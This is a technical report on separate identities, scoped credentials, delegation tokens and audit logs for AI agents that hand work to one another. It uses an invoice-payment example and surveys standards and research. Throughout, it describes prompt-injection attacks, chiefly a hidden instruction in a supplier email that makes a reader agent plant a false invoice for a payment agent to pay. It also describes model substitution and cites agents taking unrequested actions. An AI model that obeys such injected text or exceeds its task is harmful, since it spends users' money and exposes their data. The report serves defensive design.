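# Separate Identities and Credentials for AI Agents That Delegate to One Another, and the Logs That Record Their Use

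## How AI agents hand work to one another, and whose credentials they use

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next step and operates other software, such as a mailbox or a database, to take it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents as systems that can make decisions and act "with limited human supervision" towards complex goals. Agents also pass parts of their work to other agents. The receiving agent usually needs access to a protected system, and it can use either the credentials of the user or agent above it or credentials of its own. That choice affects how much an attacker gains by taking control of one agent, and how much an investigator can find out afterwards.

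### Agents, tools and delegation

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it supplies a list of tools, which are operations on other systems, each with a description and a set of inputs. In a tool call, the model's output requests one of these tools, and the software carries out the operation and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. An agent working on an invoice might make separate tool calls to search a mailbox, open a message, read the attachment and write a record. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, points out that many tools do little more than pass requests to interfaces that services already offer to ordinary programs. To the service, an agent is therefore another piece of client software requesting access.

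An orchestrating agent divides a task and hands the parts to other agents, and those it starts for this purpose are called sub-agents. According to Anthropic's documentation for its agent software, the main agent starts a sub-agent through a tool call containing a text prompt. The sub-agent normally begins a fresh conversation with that prompt, makes its own tool calls, and returns only its final message, so the main agent does not read any files the sub-agent opened. Sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, so one user request can produce a tree of agents. Agents that belong to different organisations can delegate in a similar way over a network. In any such agent chain, the upstream agent delegates work and the downstream agent receives it.

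One agent hands work to another by sending it instructions in natural language. A prompt such as "pay this week's invoices" does not give the receiving agent permission to pay anything, and neither does the presence of a payment tool on its list. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) makes the same distinction between the tool list, which determines what an agent can invoke, and authorization, which governs what it may do.

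### Identity and permission

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may do what it asks. A payments system, for example, first checks that a request comes from the account named in it, and then checks whether that account may send money. South notes that when an agent works for a person, the system has to authenticate both the agent software and the user, and also capture what the user meant to delegate.

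A principal is any person, program or agent that a system can identify and grant permissions to. It proves its identity or its permission with a credential, which may be a secret, a key or a token. Many organisations run a central identity service that registers principals and issues, exchanges and revokes their credentials. A token usually has a scope, which is the list of operations and resources it permits. For example, one token may permit only reading a mailbox, while another may also permit sending from it.

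Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for any person or program that holds them. According to NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agents and identity management, the same is true of API keys, the fixed strings that many services give to programs. The post adds that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs.

When an identity service registers an agent, it may be unclear what "the agent" is. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the trained model, the configured agent (a model plus its instructions and tools) and the running instance, and note that one configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous instances. For delegation, an agent's own identity attaches to the configured agent or to the instance, so two agents built on the same model can have quite different permissions. Otsuka and colleagues also note that proof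 that a trusted process is making a request does not guarantee what the process will do next.

Prompt injection is the main reason for that worry. An attacker places instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or an email. The model receives them in the same text as its legitimate instructions and may follow them. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the directorate wrote with partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a phishing email containing a malicious prompt that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. The attacker steals no password. The agent has already logged in and its requests carry valid credentials, so authentication succeeds every time. Authorization, which determines what those credentials permit, can still limit the damage.

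An agent counts as compromised here if an attacker steers it, through prompt injection or otherwise, or has stolen its credentials. Its reach is everything it can then affect, directly with its credentials or indirectly by asking other agents.

### An invoice workflow

Suppose a finance manager's account carries 40 permissions across five systems: email, accounting, payments, contracts and payroll. The manager asks a coordinating agent to settle the invoices that came in this week, and the coordinator delegates to two agents. A reader agent opens supplier emails and needs 2 permissions, one to read the supplier mailbox and one to record invoice details in the accounting system. A payment agent needs 3 permissions, to read the recorded invoices, send payments and mark invoices as paid. The whole job takes 5 of the manager's 40 permissions.

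The reader agent is the most exposed because anyone can send it an email, and it also needs the fewest permissions. The permissions it actually has depend on which of four credential arrangements the organisation uses.

| Arrangement | What the payments system receives | What its log shows | Permissions open to the reader agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared service account | The key that all three agents use | A payment by the service account, with no user and no particular agent | At least 5 |
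| The user's token, passed down the chain | The manager's token | A payment by the manager | Up to 40 |
| The upstream agent's credentials, passed down | The coordinator's token | A payment by the coordinator | 5 |
| A separate identity for each agent, with recorded delegation | The payment agent's own token, which also names the manager and the coordinator | A payment by the payment agent, at the coordinator's request, for the manager | 2 |

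A service account is an account that belongs to software instead of a person. It is easy to set up, but it must hold every permission that any of its users needs, so the reader agent can send payments under this arrangement. If other workflows share the account, the total rises above 5. Sharing an account also makes the logs less informative. An article on delegation from the technology publisher O'Reilly, whose author is developing a protocol to address the problem, notes that when three agents share a service account, all their actions look alike in the logs. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes a similar arrangement as current practice on its own platform, where agents log in with fixed secrets, requests between agents carry no user identity, and tools further down the chain sometimes rely on shared tokens with broad access.

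Passing the user's token down also takes little work. The coordinator gets a token when the manager logs in, and each agent below it attaches the same token to its requests. Engineers call this impersonation. In a draft of the internet standard on token exchange, Jones defines it as making the impersonator "indistinguishable from" the principal it impersonates, from the recipient's point of view. According to South, services often log agents' calls as if the user had made them. People get the same result by giving an agent their password or by running it under their own account on a laptop. NIST lists both among common practices. The figure of 40 assumes that the token permits everything the manager's account can do. A narrower token would lower the figure, but not below 5 as long as every agent in the chain has to use the same token.

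The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely adopted standard for connecting models to tools, forbids token passthrough, a form of this arrangement in which a tool server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it there. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) explains, among other reasons, that clients can bypass controls that depend on which service a token is for, and that the server can no longer tell its clients apart, which damages the audit trail.

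In the third arrangement, the coordinator has its own credentials and the agents below it use them. This often happens without anyone deciding on it, because a sub-agent that runs inside the same program as its parent can use connections the program has already opened, without being passed a token. The O'Reilly article describes a similar case, in which a finance assistant with access to a customer database asks a summarising agent to go through recent transactions. The summarising agent then works on customer records, although no policy gave it access to them. In the invoice workflow, the reader agent's permissions drop from 40 to 5, because the coordinator's credentials cover only this job. The reader agent can no longer reach payroll or contracts, but it still has the permission a thief would want, which is to send money.

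The second and third arrangements are both forms of credential inheritance, in which the downstream agent acts with the credentials or tool access of the agent or user above it.

In the fourth arrangement, each agent has its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise developers to "construct each agent as a distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates. An administrator can then restrict or cut off the reader agent and leave the payment agent running. The token records the delegation. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the finished standard, defines token exchange, in which an agent asks the identity service to swap one token for another with a different holder or scope. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) applies token exchange to agents. One field of the signed token holds the user's identity, another holds the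 agent's, and each further hand-off adds a level. The payments system can read the whole path from the token it receives.

However, recording the delegation path does not reduce anyone's permissions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) criticizes the existing standards because they can document who acted for whom but do not compute a smaller scope at each hop. A token could record three names correctly and still carry all 40 permissions. Limiting the reader agent to the 2 permissions in the last row of the table therefore also requires attenuation, a rule that each delegation may keep or reduce authority but never add to it, and someone must have worked out that the agent needs only those 2. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise calls for giving downstream agents task-specific permissions instead of broad authority from upstream.

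If the coordinator hands on parts of its own authority, it must first hold all 5 permissions, which makes it a more valuable target than either agent below it. If the identity service instead grants permissions directly to the reader and payment agents, the coordinator needs none of the 5. The O'Reilly article favors the second approach for a similar chain, in which a bookkeeping agent passes a payment request to a banking agent and never has the power to move money itself.

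### What an attack on the reader agent could do

Suppose a supplier's email contains hidden instructions and the reader agent follows them. If the agent holds the manager's full token, it can send money, alter contracts and open payroll files. Its own 2 permissions don't let it do any of this directly, but it can still write a false invoice with the attacker's bank account into the accounting system, and the payment agent may pay it without exceeding its own 3 permissions. The payment agent would then be what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program induced to use its legitimate authority by someone who lacks that authority.

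The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its outputs. An attacker who compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow gains the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every entry carries a trusted agent's identity. The agent's having its own identity helps little here because its permissions are far too broad.

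Besides each service's own log, investigators may have two other records. One is the workflow trace, in which the agent software records the prompts, steps, tool calls and hand-offs within a task. In Anthropic's software, for example, messages from a sub-agent include an identifier that links them to the tool call that started that sub-agent. For the invoice attack, a full trace would include the malicious email and whatever the reader agent did next.

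An identity-layer log is the identity service's record of credential events, such as issuing, exchanging or refusing a token, changing privileges, or revoking a credential. If the reader agent asked for a token to send payments and the identity service refused, the log would include both the request and the refusal. If the agents shared a service account, there might be no such event to record, because the reader agent would already have the key.

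The evidence needs to show whether separate identities and identity-layer logs limit what a compromised agent can reach, both through its own credentials and through other agents that act on its output. If they do, the evidence also needs to show how much of that limit comes from the separate identity and how much from the shorter list of permissions that goes with it.

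## The argument from security theory

The case for separate identities rests on two ideas that are decades older than language models. Under the principle of least privilege, a program should have only the permissions its job requires. This principle explains most of the benefit of giving each agent its own identity in the invoice workflow. The second idea, the confused deputy problem, explains why the payment agent may still pay the false invoice.

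### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for protecting data on shared computers. One was that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job." This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the interactions among privileged programs, which makes improper use less likely, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse.

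The principle would be worth following even if nobody attacked agents, because an agent can't send money by mistake if it has no permission to send money. In a review of 39 papers, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, Rashidi (2026) reports that agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1% under realistic prompting.

Saltzer and Schroeder define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and "thus the unit of accountability." Agents that share a credential are therefore one principal, with one list of permissions and one name in the log.

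Least privilege does not by itself require separate identities. If the reader and payment agents shared a token limited to this job, the reader agent's permissions would already fall from 40 to 5. Only the further reduction to 2 requires a credential that the reader agent does not share with the payment agent.

Even then, the identity service could issue two tokens in the manager's name, one with 2 permissions and one with 3. This would limit the reader agent just as well, because the limit comes from the short list of permissions and the separate credential. However, the payments system would still receive only the manager's name. A separate identity makes it possible to attribute the reader agent's actions to it, and to restrict or cut off that agent alone.

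### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Users could run the compiler and name a file to receive debugging output.

Tymshare's programmers later made the compiler collect statistics on how people used the programming language and write them to a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license," which let it write to any file in its own directory. That directory also held the billing file, BILL. A user who had learned this name ran the compiler and gave BILL as the file for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the company's billing information.

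The user had no permission to write to BILL, but the compiler did. Hardy considers and rejects several repairs. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but users have good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but the directory did not exist under that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users might have legitimate access to files in it. It could refuse BILL, but SYSX held other sensitive files. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler a license for a different purpose.

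A narrower license would have helped only partly. If the compiler had been able to write to STAT and nothing else in SYSX, BILL would have been safe, but a user could still have named STAT as the output file and destroyed the statistics. Hardy notes that any solution must protect STAT too. Least privilege therefore limits the damage a confused deputy can do but does not prevent the confusion.

Hardy argues that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its license and the user who ran it, and could not specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between the two. Some applications soon turned out to need more than two, and resources other than files also needed protection.

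The payment agent is in the same position as the compiler when it takes a bank account number from a record that another agent wrote. It already has only the 3 permissions it needs, so removing any would not help.

### Direct and indirect reach

In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority. A program's permissions cover what it may do to objects it can access directly. Its authority also includes the effects it can cause through permitted interactions with other programs. In their example, Bob lacks permission to read a password file, but Alice has it and sends him copies of the text, so Bob has the authority to read the file.

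The same distinction divides a compromised agent's reach into direct and indirect reach. Direct reach is all the permissions carried by the credentials the agent holds or can obtain. If the identity service would give the reader agent a payment token on request, the agent's direct reach includes sending payments even before it asks. Indirect reach is what other agents will do at its request or because of what it writes. This report uses these two terms, which are not standard, to compare the credential arrangements.

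The compromised reader agent can directly use 40 permissions with the manager's token, but only 2 with its own identity. Having its own identity may not reduce what it can do indirectly through the payment agent, because the false invoice looks the same whichever credential the reader agent used to write it.

An agent's indirect reach depends on how the other agents behave, which is hard to predict. Miller and Shapiro point out that the arrangement of permissions alone still gives a conservative upper bound, found by assuming that every program might do anything it is permitted to do. The table shows this bound for the invoice workflow.

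| Credentials | Direct reach of the reader agent | Upper bound on reach through the payment agent | How the attacker gets a payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents use the manager's token | 40 | 40 | The reader agent sends it |
| Both agents use the coordinator's token | 5 | 5 | The reader agent sends it |
| The reader agent has its own identity and the payment agent uses the manager's token | 2 | 40 | The payment agent has to be persuaded |
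| Each agent has its own identity | 2 | 3 | The payment agent has to be persuaded |

If each agent has its own identity, the direct and indirect permissions add up to 5, the same total as when both use the coordinator's token. By this measure, separate identities are no better than a narrow shared token. But they do force the attacker to go through the payment agent, where the organisation can add a check. For example, the payment agent's software could require a person to confirm any new bank account. An attacker could bypass this check if the reader agent could send money itself.

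Giving an identity only to the most exposed agent is also not enough. If the payment agent still uses the manager's token, an attacker who controls the reader agent's output may be able to persuade the payment agent to use any of the 40 permissions.

### The intersection rule

An agent's own identity limits what the agent can do, but not who can ask the agent to act. Suppose a company sets up a reporting agent with its own identity and permission to read all five systems, because different departments ask it different questions. An intern who can read only email asks the agent for a summary of payroll. The payroll system receives the agent's valid token and returns the data, which the agent passes on to the intern.

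An agent with broad standing permissions can give every user the benefit of them, including someone with almost no access. The agent then acts as a confused deputy for that person, even though it stays within its own permissions and the log correctly names it. Impersonation creates a different problem because it gives the agent all of the user's permissions.

The usual remedy is to allow an action only if three separate sets of permissions all contain it:

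allowed actions = U ∩ G ∩ C

Here U is what the user may do, G is what the user has delegated for this task, and C is the agent's ceiling, the most that an administrator will let it do. The intern's request fails because payroll is outside U. If the manager asks the payment agent only for a list of unpaid invoices, an attempt to send money fails because it is outside G, even though the manager and the agent are both allowed to send payments on other occasions. The reader agent can't send money for anyone, because payments are outside its C.

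In a Red Hat demonstration, an agent acting for a user has only the permissions that both of them hold. A user, Bob, belongs to Finance and Admin and can open 3 of 5 documents. He delegates to a summarizing agent that has access to Finance and Engineering. They share only Finance, so the agent can open 2 documents for him, the financial report and a public one. Another agent has access to every department, but it can't open the HR document for Bob because Bob can't open it himself. The policy engine refuses any agent request that isn't made on behalf of a user. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) similarly requires an agent to have both an active session in the right scope and a chain of delegation from a user who may view the resource.

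The grant for the task, G, is the hardest of the three sets to write down. Administrators can list in advance what users and agents may do, but the task often arrives as a sentence such as "pay this week's invoices." *SentinelAgent* (2026) argues that no deterministic algorithm can tell without error whether one natural-language delegation preserves the intent of the one above it, unless the language is restricted to a formal grammar. It relies on Rice's theorem, which concerns the behaviour of computer programs, and the step from programs to English sentences is loose. It is still reasonable to conclude that someone has to translate the sentence into a list of permitted operations, and that the translation can be wrong.

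Red Hat's engine allows only the permissions that every actor in the chain holds, so a compromised reader agent can't get a transfer by asking the payment agent for one. But the same rule would block every invoice payment that goes through a coordinator with none of the 5 permissions, which is the safer design that the O'Reilly article favors. A designer has to either give the coordinator all 5 permissions or record separately what each agent may do itself and what it may ask others to do.

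The false invoice passes the intersection test because the manager may send payments, the task is to pay this week's invoices, and the payment agent's ceiling includes payments. The reader agent is not in the payment agent's chain of delegation, because it influenced the payment through a record in the accounting system and never made a request.

### Whether authority should travel with the request

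Most organisations control access by identity. Each resource has an access control list, which specifies the principals that may use it and what each may do. When a requester asks for the resource, the system checks the list for the requester's identity. In a capability system, the requester instead presents a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket proving that the presenter may access the object it names.

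Hardy's solution to the compiler problem was to use capabilities. The compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and each user would supply a capability for the output file instead of its name. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for it, so the compiler would not need to check names.

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) turned this into a general case against access control lists. They argue that lists separate the name of a resource from the authority to use it, so lists and capabilities are not just two ways of storing the same table of who may access what, as many people had thought. A program that asks for a file by name uses whatever authority it has, without selecting which to use. They call this ambient authority and consider it a main cause of confused deputies.

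Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with two Unix commands that copy a file. The command "cp foo.txt bar.txt" gives the copying program two names, so the program needs permission to open any file the user might name. With "cat < foo.txt > bar.txt", the shell opens the two files and passes them to the program, which needs no other access. An agent that receives the manager's token and a sentence describing the task is in the same position as cp.

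Another of their objections applies especially to separate agent identities. A list has to name its subjects, and the names are hard to keep up to date when subjects constantly appear and disappear. Miller and colleagues say that list-based systems therefore group programs under broad accounts, and in 2003 they knew of no such system that treated each running process as a separate subject. An agent configuration that runs as thousands of short-lived instances presents the same difficulty. Capabilities avoid this difficulty because nobody has to add a new program to a list before giving it a capability.

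An access control list does not prevent the invoice attack. The payment agent is on the payments system's list, so the request succeeds whichever bank account it names. In a capability design, the payment agent would start with no power to pay anyone, and each payment would need a capability from whoever requested it. The reader agent has no such capability to give, so its false record could not authorize a payment. Zhou and Zhang make a related distinction between information that may inform a decision and a source with the authority to approve it.

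But the coordinator still has to give the payment agent some capability, and one that lets it pay every invoice recorded this week would cover the false one. If each capability instead covered a single supplier and was tied to a bank account that a person had confirmed, there would be none for the attacker's account and the payment would fail. A dishonest supplier could still inflate its own bill. An identity-based system could get the same protection from a list of approved accounts, but an administrator would have to think of adding that rule. The capability design doesn't need the extra rule because the restriction is part of the request.

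Miller and colleagues concede that a program using capabilities can still be tricked into misusing them if it mixes up their purposes, for instance by trying each one until one works. A language model that reads instructions and untrusted data in the same text seems likely to make this mistake, so the software around the model would have to tie each capability to the request it is meant for.

Many agent credentials are also bearer tokens, which the holder can copy for anyone, like a key. The stricter systems that Miller and colleagues defend keep capabilities apart from ordinary data and let a program pass one only to a program it already has access to. Neither restriction applies to an agent that can paste its token into an email. Specialists still discuss whether such tokens count as capabilities. In *Comparing capability systems*, a mailing-list exchange (Karp and Miller, 2026), Karp counts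 OAuth tokens, the common type of web access token, as capabilities that holders narrow through token exchange. Miller replies that the access model and its technical implementation are separate questions.

Miller and colleagues describe a way to revoke capabilities, which critics have often claimed is impossible. Alice gives Bob access to a forwarder, a small program that passes his messages on to Carol. When Alice tells the forwarder to stop, Bob loses access to Carol, as does anyone he shared that access with. This works without a central list, but Alice has to set it up in advance. It also doesn't show who used the access, which someone investigating a compromised agent would want to know.

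The two approaches can be combined. *AGENTCAP* (2026) puts the permitted action, resource, expiry time and number of calls into a signed capability token that also names an agent. A gateway then checks that the agent presenting the token is the one named in it, so a thief who copies the token would also have to impersonate that agent. Later tests of token formats look at how well such tokens enforce attenuation.

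### Formal results on agent chains

Three recent papers prove results about chains of agents. Each proof depends on assumptions that matter in the invoice workflow.

#### Bounded Agents

*Bounded Agents* describes a chain that starts with a person and continues through agents, each with its own verifiable identity. An agent's scope consists of permitted resources, action types and data classes, plus prohibited combinations of actions. At each hop, software outside the model keeps only the permissions that the next agent's role also allows, and combines the prohibitions. The chain also has a damage budget, and the amount used by earlier agents carries over to each later one.

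It follows that the resources an agent can affect never increase from one hop to the next, because an intersection can't be larger than either of the sets that went into it and the remaining budget can only fall. This puts an upper bound on direct reach, but the bound doesn't have to shrink at each hop. If nobody narrows the roles, an agent five hops down may have the same 40 permissions as the agent at the top.

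The paper's other theorem concerns actions that are harmful only in combination, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an external email. Suppose every forbidden outcome requires some pair of action types, and the policy prohibits at least one such pair for each outcome. Then no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome, because the system would refuse the action that completes the pair. The theorem also requires that the policy stay fixed during the session and that the system check actions one at a time, since two agents acting at once could each perform one action of a prohibited pair undetected.

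The list of prohibited pairs also has to be complete. *Bounded Agents* tested this on 1,054 prepared attacks from a public benchmark, checking the policy's decisions without running a live model. None of the 544 attempts to steal data succeeded with the full list, but 39.9% did when one pair was missing. Rashidi found a similar dependence across the field, where every enforcement mechanism reviewed assumes an honest policy author and none addresses mistakes in the policy.

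The remaining 510 attacks did harm with a single action, and 60.4% of them succeeded even with the full list. The false invoice is this kind of attack. Paying an attacker and paying a supplier involve the same types of action in the same order, so a rule that blocks one blocks both. The system also tracks combinations only within a session, so the reader agent could record the invoice in one session and the payment agent could pay it in another.

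The paper's results on simulated banking tasks are better. When the researcher forced a model to attempt unauthorized transfers, 75% succeeded without the system and none did with it. The system also hindered legitimate work. A model completed 68.8% of its banking tasks without the system, 58.8% with it when a simulated person could approve sensitive actions, and 50.0% with it when nobody could.

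#### Revoking one delegation

In *VERA*, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) ask which agents should lose access when someone withdraws a single delegation. The answer is simple in a chain but not in a network, where several agents may delegate to the same one. They assume an agent remains authorized as long as at least one unbroken path of valid delegations leads to it from a trusted starting point. Withdrawing a delegation should therefore remove access from exactly those agents that had such a path before the withdrawal and have none after it.

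Suppose an auditing agent also delegates work to the reader agent. If the coordinator withdraws its delegation, the reader agent should keep working for the auditor. A system that cuts off everything below a withdrawn delegation would interrupt the audit. The opposite error occurs when a delegation chain crosses into another organisation and the revocation stops at the boundary, so agents on the other side keep access they should have lost.

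Liu and colleagues replayed 1,960 withdrawals of access on workflows built with LangGraph, a common agent framework. In 320 cases, the affected agent had another valid path to its access. Their rule preserved that access in all 320, while the automatic cascade always removed it. Revocation that stopped at the organisation's boundary missed agents in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have reached beyond it. The workflows were controlled examples, so these results don't measure how often the errors occur in practice.

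They also warn against handling several withdrawals separately. If the coordinator and the auditor both withdraw, the reader agent should be removed, but neither withdrawal removes it when handled alone because the other path remains. In random networks, combining the correct results for each separate withdrawal missed at least one agent that should have been removed in about 21% of the sampled cases.

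When an agent is compromised, an administrator has to revoke the agent itself. If only one delegation were withdrawn, the reader agent would keep its access through the auditor, as the rule intends. Liu and colleagues agree that revoking the agent suits cases such as a stolen key. The agent needs its own identity for this, because if the reader agent and the payment agent share a service account, revoking the reader agent's access also stops the payment agent.

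The proof covers only revocations that the verifying system has already received, and it assumes that organisations do not sign contradictory records. To allow for delay, Liu and colleagues suggest multiplying an agent's request rate by the sum of the token's lifetime and the time a revocation takes to arrive. An agent that makes 2 requests a second, with a 10-minute token and a 1-minute delay, could make 1,320 requests after someone revokes its access.

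#### One unverifiable agent

An agent's signature on a message proves which agent sent it, but not how the agent produced it. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) considers an attacker who secretly replaces an agent's model and signs the output with the agent's valid key. One way to detect this is replay, in which a verifier reruns the declared model on the recorded input and compares the results.

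Zhou proves that a single agent nobody can check in this way undermines verification for every agent downstream. Suppose a chain runs from the reader agent to the coordinator to the payment agent, and nobody can replay the reader agent. A verifier can still confirm that the coordinator and the payment agent processed their inputs faithfully. But the coordinator's input came from the reader agent and may be false, so everything computed from it may be false too. According to Zhou, a checkpoint after the uncheckable agent can restore verification for the rest of the chain. The checkpoint could be a human review, a second independent run, or special hardware that attests to which program ran.

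The number of agents that can be verified by replay depends partly on how consistently their models repeat an output. In Zhou's tests of nine models, the average similarity between repeated outputs ranged from 0.169 to 0.987, where 1 means identical text. Replay also gives only statistical assurance. If an agent passes 50 random checks, the verifier can be 99% confident that its outputs diverge from the declared model's on no more than about 9% of similar inputs.

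The theorem addresses model substitution, but prompt injection does not require substituting the model. In the invoice attack, the reader agent runs its declared model on an email it actually received. A verifier who replays the model on that email would probably get a similar false invoice and mark the step as verified.

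## How a downstream agent obtains its own credential in current protocol designs

The reader and payment agents can have separate permissions only if each gets its own credential while the job is running. Most designs for this build on OAuth 2.0, a framework that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) combines OAuth with existing methods for identifying ordinary server programs and proposes no new protocol.

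Their text is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. The last version under that title dates from July 2026. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and replaced it with draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The group is working on that text, and adoption does not make it a standard.

A reader can tell from a specification which requests a system would refuse if its developers followed the text, but not how many developers follow it or how well their systems withstand attack. IETF documents use "MUST" for requirements, "SHOULD" for recommendations and "MAY" for options. Several of the protections that matter most when an agent is compromised are only recommendations or options.

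### Proving which program is asking

Kasselman and colleagues treat agents as workloads, the engineering term for any running program that does a job. They require each agent to have a unique identifier and a credential that proves the agent controls that identifier. SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a widely deployed standard, is one way to provide both. A SPIFFE identifier combines the name of a trust domain, such as one company's systems, with a path to a single workload, such as "invoices/payment-agent".

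The payment agent starts with no credential. A provisioning component collects facts about it, which may include where it is running, how it is configured and whether its software matches an approved version. If these satisfy local policy, the component issues a short-lived credential and renews it automatically before it expires, so nobody has to store a password in the agent's configuration.

Some SPIFFE credential formats tie an agent's identifier to a public key, and the agent proves its identity by signing with the matching private key. SPIFFE also has a short-lived bearer format.

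Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the language model access to any credential. The software around the model holds the credentials, so hidden instructions in an email can't make the model reveal one. They can still make it request a harmful tool call, which the software will then carry out using the credential.

The provisioning checks cover the program and its environment, but not what the agent has read. A reader agent that has just opened a malicious email is still running its approved software, so it would probably pass the checks at the next renewal. The checks also can't distinguish between agents that the platform identifies as one program. If the reader and payment agents run in the same process, giving each its own name limits an attacker only if the agent software keeps their keys separate.

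### From the manager's approval to a payment

The manager first logs in to the identity service in a browser and approves the coordinator's request for the job's 5 permissions. The coordinator never sees the manager's password. It receives a code and exchanges it for a token. In Kasselman and colleagues' design, the coordinator authenticates during this exchange with its own short-lived credential instead of a fixed secret.

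The agents can get the remaining tokens through the token exchange that Jones and colleagues define in RFC 8693. A request contains a subject token, which represents the party the work is for, and may contain an actor token, which represents the party that will do the work. The requester can also name the scope it wants and an audience, which is the service where it intends to use the new token. The identity service validates the tokens, applies its own policy, and returns either a new token or an error.

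In the invoice workflow, the exchanges for a payment could go as follows:

1. The coordinator sends the identity service the manager's token as the subject token and its own identity token as the actor token. It asks for a token addressed to the payment agent.
2. The coordinator sends this new token to the payment agent along with the instructions. The payment agent checks the token before accepting the job, as any protected service would.
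3. The payment agent sends the identity service the token it has just received as the subject token, and its own identity token as the actor token. It asks for a token addressed to the payments system.
4. The payment agent presents the result to the payments system, which checks the signature, audience, scope and expiry time.

The table shows simplified contents for each token, assuming that the job starts at 10:00.

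| Field | Manager's token, held by the coordinator | Coordinator's token for the payment agent | Payment agent's token for the payments system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`) | Manager | Manager | Manager |
| Actor (`act`) | None, but a `may_act` field names the coordinator | Coordinator | Payment agent, with the coordinator nested inside |
| Audience (`aud`) | Identity service | Payment agent | Payments system |
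| Scope (`scope`) | The job's 5 permissions | The payment agent's 3 permissions | Send payments |
| Expiry (`exp`) | 11:00 | 10:10 | 10:02 |

Written out, the token that reaches the payments system looks like this:

```
{
  "sub": "manager",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payment-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "coordinator" }
  },
  "aud": "payments-system",
  "scope": "payments:send",
  "exp": "10:02"
}
```

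A real token would also contain the issuer's name and signature, and it would give the expiry time as a count of seconds.

The payment agent needs a separate token for the accounting system, where it reads invoices and marks them as paid. It could ask for one token that covers both services, but Jones and colleagues point out that every scope in such a request applies at every service. If the scopes were simply "read," "update" and "send," a token for two services would allow 6 combinations of scope and service, but the agent needs only 3.

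The audience field also helps with a problem from the theory, that a coordinator must hold authority before passing it on. The coordinator's token for the payment agent lists 3 permissions, but the payments system would reject it because of its audience. The coordinator can therefore pass on the power to send money but can't use that token to send any itself. However, it still holds the manager's token with all 5 permissions, so the identity service must also refuse to let the coordinator exchange that token for a payments token of its own.

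RFC 8693 leaves that refusal to the operator's policy. It suggests limiting the scope and lifetime of tokens, but doesn't require a new token to be as narrow as the one it came from.

The token exchange rules also let each operator decide whether a requester must authenticate. Without authentication, according to the rules, anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. Giving an agent its own identity lets the identity service check whether that particular agent may act for the user.

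The identity service should also check that the subject and actor tokens belong to the same job. Otherwise, if the reader agent obtained a token that the manager approved for payroll work, it could present that token with its own identity token, and both would be valid. The `may_act` field could prevent this exchange by listing who may act for the manager, but the field is optional.

An exchange does not revoke the original tokens, and revoking one of them later does not necessarily revoke the new token. If an administrator revokes the manager's token at 10:01, the payments token may still work until 10:02 and the coordinator's token until 10:10. Jones and colleagues say that passing a revocation on to other tokens may be desirable but that the protocol does not generally do so. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that services subscribe to security alerts and discard the affected tokens, though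 subscribing is optional.

Short token lifetimes reduce the damage. In the earlier example based on the *VERA* formula, replacing the 10-minute token with a 2-minute one would cut the possible requests after revocation from 1,320 to 360. This helps against an attacker who is copying thousands of records, but a single request may be enough to send a large payment.

### Delegation and impersonation

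The token above represents delegation because it names both the manager and the agent acting for the manager. If the payment agent left out the actor token, the exchange could only produce impersonation. The new token could have the same subject, audience, scope and expiry time, but it would have no `act` field, so the payments system would treat the request as the manager's own.

As with the two tokens in the manager's name described earlier, the agent would gain no permissions, but the payments system could not attribute the request to the agent. The identity service may still be able to identify the agent that requested the token, in which case its log could be the only record of the agent's involvement.

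Jones and colleagues let the identity service decide whether to issue a token that names both parties, even when a request includes an actor token. Giving every agent an identity therefore does not guarantee delegation.

The receiving service must base its access decision on the token's main fields and the current actor, which here is the payment agent. Earlier actors, such as the coordinator, are "informational only."

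Suppose an administrator learns at 10:01 that an attacker controls the coordinator. The payments system can read the coordinator's name in the payment agent's token, but the standard does not let it refuse the payment for that reason. The administrator has to block further exchanges involving the coordinator at the identity service, and either revoke the tokens already issued or wait for them to expire.

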